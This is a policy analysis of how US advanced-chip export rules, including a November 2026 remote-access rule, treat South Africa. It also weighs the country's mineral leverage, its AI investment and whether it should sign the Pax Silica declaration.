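The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, would have restricted countries' access to advanced chips by tier, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. South Africa was in the middle tier, along with India. The US Commerce Department promised a replacement but had not issued one by June 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

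The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formally rescinded the tiers in its replacement rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Whether a shipment needs a licence now depends mainly on where the chips are going, who owns the data centre and who will use it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Advanced chips need a licence if they are going to countries in three parts of Group D, which cover national security concerns (D:1), missile technology (D:4) and arms embargoes (D:5), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a law firm's summary. The November rule adds Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. South Africa is not one of those five,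 and the bureau's official country list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, puts it in Groups A and B but not in D. An ordinary shipment of advanced chips to South Africa therefore needs no American licence.

Signing Pax Silica evidently does not determine how the rule treats a country:

| Country | Position | Licence for chips going to a locally owned data centre? |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | WAICO founder, outside Pax Silica | No |
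| Kenya | WAICO founder, outside Pax Silica | No |
| Japan | Founding signatory of Pax Silica | No |
| Singapore | Founding signatory of Pax Silica | Yes |
| Qatar | Signatory of Pax Silica | Yes |
| Kazakhstan | In both | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Signatory of Pax Silica | Yes, except for the government and approved companies |

Singapore is the most striking case. It signed the San Francisco Declaration as one of Washington's nine "aligned partners" on 15 November, the date on the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau put Singapore on the list because it sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips there will be diverted to buyers the United States wants to keep them from. Two days later, Singapore was reviewing the controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.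 Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The bureau's own explanation fits the list of five added countries better than the idea that they were being punished for joining WAICO. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia helped found WAICO, but Singapore and Thailand had not joined, and the rule left out South Africa, Kenya and several other founders.

The Emirates are the best evidence that signing might help. They joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and in July the bureau let their government and a few named AI companies obtain advanced chips without a licence. However, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026) attributes the change to defence ties, cooperation against Iran, effective Emirati export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It also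 cites a bilateral AI agreement from May 2025, seven months before Pax Silica began. South Africa could not gain most of those advantages by signing a declaration.

The concession also came with conditions. Two Emirati AI companies must apply to keep their approved status if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. Other commercial buyers in the Emirates still need a licence or individual approval, so a typical company in Dubai faces more paperwork than one in Johannesburg.

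### An order for 1,000 chips

Suppose a data centre in Johannesburg orders 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips. The seller would have to work through five checks:

1. American law covers the chips even if they travel straight from Taiwan to South Africa, because it extends to foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.
2. The destination does not trigger a licence, since South Africa is outside the restricted groups and the five added countries.
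3. The seller checks who owns the data centre. A buyer with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country needs a licence wherever it operates, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May.
4. The seller checks who will use the chips. A licence is necessary if it knows that the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from those same countries.
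5. Separate rules still apply to blacklisted companies and to prohibited uses, such as weapons of mass destruction.

If the data centre has a South African owner and ordinary local customers, the seller can ship the chips without approval from the US State Department or Commerce Department. The South African government does not have to apply for anything.

The fourth check needs some arithmetic. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, an older but still powerful chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so:

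- One H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.
- An order of 1,000 scores about 15.8 million.
- The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

Newer chips reach it much sooner. Nvidia's B300 scores more than 50,000, so fewer than 240 would be enough.

The limit applies to the computing power that the restricted companies receive, not to the size of the data centre. A Johannesburg operator could own 10,000 chips and need no licence if its customers were South African banks and universities. But the bureau counts linked data centres as one if they work as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's computing across several sites. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, is exempt.

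Group D:5 also includes Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which matters for a data centre serving southern Africa. Few companies from either country are likely to rent the equivalent of 758 H100s, but the operator would need to know where its largest customers are headquartered.

The answer therefore changes with the owner and the customers:

| Version of the order | American licence? |
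|---|---|
| South African owner, local customers | No |
| American owner, such as Microsoft, with local customers | No |
| Owner with a Chinese parent company | Yes |
| South African owner renting 500 H100s to Chinese companies | Probably not, unless linked sites take the total over the limit |
| South African owner renting 800 H100s to Chinese companies | Yes |
| South African owner later reselling the chips to a Chinese company | Yes, for the resale |

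When a licence is needed, the bureau decides, normally after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. It reviews applications under the new data-centre rule case by case. Pax Silica membership is not one of the tests, but it could still influence a decision because the State Department runs the pact and officials may weigh foreign policy. Outsiders would find that influence hard to detect.

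South Africa has had this access for some time. In the summer of 2026 the bureau was enforcing destination licences only for the three parts of Group D, so the Johannesburg order would not have needed one then either. Even if the Diffusion Rule had been enforced, a South African buyer could have imported about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Communications minister Solly Malatsi could have given TechCentral a much better answer on chips than his general defence of neutrality.

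Export permission does not guarantee prompt delivery. Nvidia decides which customers it supplies first, and large American cloud companies buy far more than any South African firm. The order would also cost tens of millions of dollars. For a local operator, the price and the wait are probably bigger obstacles than being outside Pax Silica.

### How secure is that access?

South Africa's favourable treatment could end quickly. Under the November rule, the commerce secretary can add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its possible responses include new chip licences, a lower status in the export control system and restrictions on imports from those countries.

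Washington could conceivably add South Africa to the list for political reasons, given its quarrel with Pretoria. Joining Pax Silica would offer little protection, because Singapore was a founding member and still ended up on the list. South Africa would probably protect its access better by preventing smuggling. For example, customs officers could check re-exports of AI servers, and data centres could keep proper records of their owners and large customers.

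If Washington added South Africa on the same terms as the other five countries, locally owned data centres would be worst affected. The licence requirement for those countries exempts chips going to companies with American headquarters or parents, if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Microsoft could therefore keep equipping its South African data centres while a local competitor waited for a licence. The country would still have AI computing, but it would depend more on American companies, which is the outcome its withdrawn AI policy warned about.

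South African users could also rent chips abroad. The bureau advised in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud did not count as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The November rule restricts such access for companies from China and other D:5 countries, but not for South African ones. A university in Cape Town could train a model in a European data centre, although this would be less suitable for health or tax records that the government wanted to keep in the country.

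Chinese chips are an alternative, but using them carries legal risk. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules. A South African company with American customers or suppliers would have to take that risk seriously, even though its own government has no objection to Huawei. Buying from both American and Chinese suppliers is therefore easier for ordinary cloud services than for the most advanced hardware.

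### The American AI Exports Program

The US government promotes AI sales abroad through a separate scheme, the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025, five months before the first Pax Silica signing. The program invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for particular countries or regions.

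The Commerce Department selects the packages in consultation with other departments, including State. Companies with a selected package can seek government help such as loans, loan guarantees, risk insurance and feasibility studies. They still need export licences where the normal rules require them.

The buyer's government does not join or apply to the programme, so Nvidia can sell the Johannesburg data centre 1,000 chips without using it. If the owner wanted American government financing, an industry group would have to include South Africa in its proposal and persuade Washington to select it.

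The presidential order could not have made Pax Silica membership a condition, because the pact did not yet exist. Officials choosing between a package for India and one for South Africa might still prefer India because it has signed. They might also reject the South African package because of the wider quarrel, which signing might not settle. It is unclear whether any group has proposed a package for South Africa. By staying outside, the country could therefore lose cheaper finance for American technology, but not permission to buy it.

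### What platinum and manganese are worth to AI

South Africa's mineral shares are large. The US Geological Survey's estimates for 2025 give it about 71% of the world's mined platinum, close to the "roughly 70%" that TechCentral reported. TechCentral also cites the Geological Survey for South Africa's 38% of mined manganese. But neither metal has the importance to AI that these percentages might suggest:

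| | Platinum | Manganese |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's share of world mining | About 71% | About 38% |
| Main uses | Catalytic converters, jewellery, chemical and glass production | Steel, with a smaller amount in batteries |
| Connection to AI hardware | Hard disks and equipment for making the glass fibre in circuit boards | Steel in buildings and server racks, some backup batteries |
| Where most refining takes place | South Africa | Abroad, especially China |

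Platinum is part of the magnetic layer that stores data on a hard disk. Glassmakers use platinum alloys in the heated plates through which they draw glass fibre, and circuit-board makers use cloth woven from that fibre. Both uses link platinum to AI data centres, but each disk contains very little of the metal, and glassmakers can recover and reuse most of theirs.

Ruthenium, which South African mines produce alongside platinum, may matter more. It forms another thin layer in hard disks, and chipmakers are interested in using it for very fine wiring. South Africa produces most of the world's supply, so a government seeking a deal on AI should probably include the whole platinum group in negotiations.

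Manganese is used mostly by steelmakers, who need it to remove impurities and strengthen steel and have no good substitute. Making an Nvidia chip does not require a special manganese supply chain. Data centres need steel and may have manganese in their backup batteries, but the same is true of car factories and warehouses.

### How much bargaining power do the metals bring?

South Africa is in a stronger position with platinum than most exporters are with their minerals, because its mining companies also refine the metal at home. They can sell finished metal to customers in Japan, Germany or the United States without sending it through China first. The country also holds most of the known platinum-group reserves.

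The small amount of platinum in each product could even help South Africa. As with rare earths in cars, a much higher price would add little to the cost of the finished disk, but buyers would struggle if deliveries stopped. Washington exempted platinum from its 30% tariff, which suggests that it takes this dependence seriously.

South Africa would find it difficult to use that dependence as a threat. The government would have to stop sales by its own mining companies, which employ many South Africans and need the foreign income. Buyers could draw on stocks and recycle old catalytic converters, and would have more reason to find substitutes. Most of the immediate damage would fall on carmakers, which cannot give South Africa AI chips in return. China could use rare earths more effectively because it already had a licensing system and controlled most of the processing.

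The lack of local manganese refining weakens Pretoria's position. South Africa exports most of its manganese as ore, much of it to China, which makes more than 90% of the high-purity manganese sulphate used in batteries. Gabon and Australia also mine manganese on a large scale. If South Africa restricted ore exports to China, Chinese refineries would have trouble replacing all of the ore, but South Africa would have few other places to sell it.

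South Africa has some refining experience to build on. A plant in Mbombela, in the north-east, is one of very few outside China that make high-purity manganese metal. The United States mines almost no manganese, so it has a reason to support more plants like it. But expensive electricity is a serious obstacle and has already made much of South Africa's smelting industry uncompetitive.

South Africa therefore has enough bargaining power to ask for investment in refining, but probably not enough to demand chips. It also does not need to trade minerals for permission to buy chips that American rules already let it import.

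### Could South Africa lose processing deals?

The documented disadvantage for South Africa is that it is not among the 21 economies the State Department named as priorities for Pax Silica assistance. A South African manganese refinery would have lower priority for the pact's minerals fund than a similar project in the Philippines or Kazakhstan. But the fund is small, and no South African project is known to have applied and lost.

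Washington also finances mineral projects outside Pax Silica. Before the pact existed, the US government's development finance agency agreed to support Phalaborwa, a project to recover rare earths from old phosphate waste in northern South Africa. The planned $50 million was to come through TechMet, a mining investment company partly owned by the agency. The agreement shows that American mineral finance can reach South Africa without a multilateral pact, but it is weak evidence of what the Trump administration would approve now, because it predates the worst of the quarrel.

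The more serious risk is in future contracts. Suppose Pax Silica members agreed to buy refined manganese from one another at a guaranteed minimum price. An Australian refinery could use its offtake agreement to borrow on good terms, while a South African one would have to compete with cheap Chinese material on the open market. An investor might reasonably build the refinery in Australia and keep buying South African ore.

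This exclusion would be costly because South Africa could export as much ore as before and still lose the jobs and income from processing. This is still a prediction, because the Pax Silica Declaration does not guarantee prices or reserve contracts for members. Platinum is less vulnerable because buyers have few alternative suppliers and South Africa already has the refineries.

### Where AI investment has come from

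Foreign cloud companies were investing in South Africa long before Pax Silica. These are some of the main projects:

| Company | Project | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei (China) | Johannesburg cloud region | Opened in 2019 |
| Oracle (US) | Johannesburg cloud region | Opened in January 2022 |
| Alibaba (China) | Local cloud service with BCX, a subsidiary of the South African operator Telkom | Announced in 2022 |
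| Amazon (US) | 30.4 billion rand for its Cape Town cloud region by 2029 | Announced in 2023 |
| Google (US) | Johannesburg cloud region, under a $1 billion plan for Africa | Opened in January 2024 |
| Microsoft (US) | 5.4 billion rand for cloud and AI by the end of 2027 | Announced in March 2025 |
| Cassava (pan-African) | About 3,000 Nvidia chips for a South African "AI factory" | Announced in March 2025 |

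Chinese spending is harder to compare, because the $400 million that Huawei promised for data centres and 5G laboratories covers all of Africa. The American figures are also plans and include ordinary cloud computing, so Amazon has not committed all of its 30.4 billion rand to AI chips.

All these projects began or became public before December 2025, so they cannot show how investors react to South Africa's absence from the pact. The table does show that companies found commercial reasons to invest without a Pax Silica signature. South Africa has the continent's largest data-centre market, and a cloud company that wants customers there gains a lot by being nearby.

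Cassava announced its order of 3,000 chips, three times the size of the Johannesburg example, while the Diffusion Rule was still due to take effect. If Cassava struggles to expand now, it would be wrong to blame Pax Silica without first checking the company's finances, its customers and Nvidia's delivery times.

No investor is publicly known to have moved, cancelled or delayed a South African project because of the pact, or to have chosen South Africa because it stayed outside. The lack of known cases does not rule out an effect, because a company that chooses India over South Africa rarely publishes the comparison. A year is also a short time for an effect on data centres to appear, and effects on refineries would take longer.

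According to a Reuters report republished by TechCentral, Pax Silica members have access to "shared investment opportunities in AI-related projects". This could be an advantage, but the report does not name any opportunity closed to outsiders. The $250 million that the State Department announced for its fund is also modest, at less than a sixth of Amazon's roughly $1.7 billion plan for Cape Town.

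Decisions by investors and banks could make the pact more important than its budget suggests. A Gulf sovereign wealth fund might prefer projects in member countries, or a bank might treat membership as a sign of lower political risk. But the effect of staying outside would be hard to separate from the effects of American tariffs, the diplomatic quarrel and South Africa's rules on foreign ownership. Investors had reason to worry about all of these before Washington launched Pax Silica.

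### What signing could cost

Signing would also have drawbacks, mainly because of China. China is South Africa's largest single trading partner and buys large amounts of its ore. In June 2025 China announced that it would remove tariffs on goods from 53 African countries, including South Africa. South African exporters facing higher American tariffs have good reason to protect their access to the Chinese market.

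China has punished countries for political decisions before. It restricted Australian barley, wine and coal from 2020, after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and blocked much of its trade with Lithuania after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. If South Africa signed, China might respond, for example, by delaying customs clearance for its fruit or by favouring manganese from Gabon. But Chinese steelmakers and battery companies would have to replace a lot of South African ore, which gives China a reason to be careful.

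Australia and Chile are the best comparisons because both signed Pax Silica and sell large amounts of minerals to China. There is no clear case of China cutting their trade in response. Their experience suggests that signing alone might not provoke severe retaliation, but South Africa would be changing sides more visibly because it helped found WAICO only months earlier.

If the State Department enforced its draft letter, South Africa would have to leave WAICO first. Leaving should have few legal consequences if South Africa has not ratified the agreement, but it would give up its vote and embarrass its science minister, Blade Nzimande, who had promised to help get the organisation running.

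Signing the non-binding declaration would cost South Africa little directly. Membership could become expensive later if the San Francisco working groups wrote security standards and Washington expected every member to adopt them. Replacing Huawei network equipment, for example, would be expensive for South African operators.

Signing Pax Silica now would risk displeasing China without improving South Africa's formal access to chips. If Washington offered a funded manganese refinery with guaranteed buyers, the government would have a concrete benefit to weigh against the risk to its trade with China. It could also ask for the same refinery in a bilateral agreement, as Kenya has done for its own minerals, and decide on Pax Silica later.
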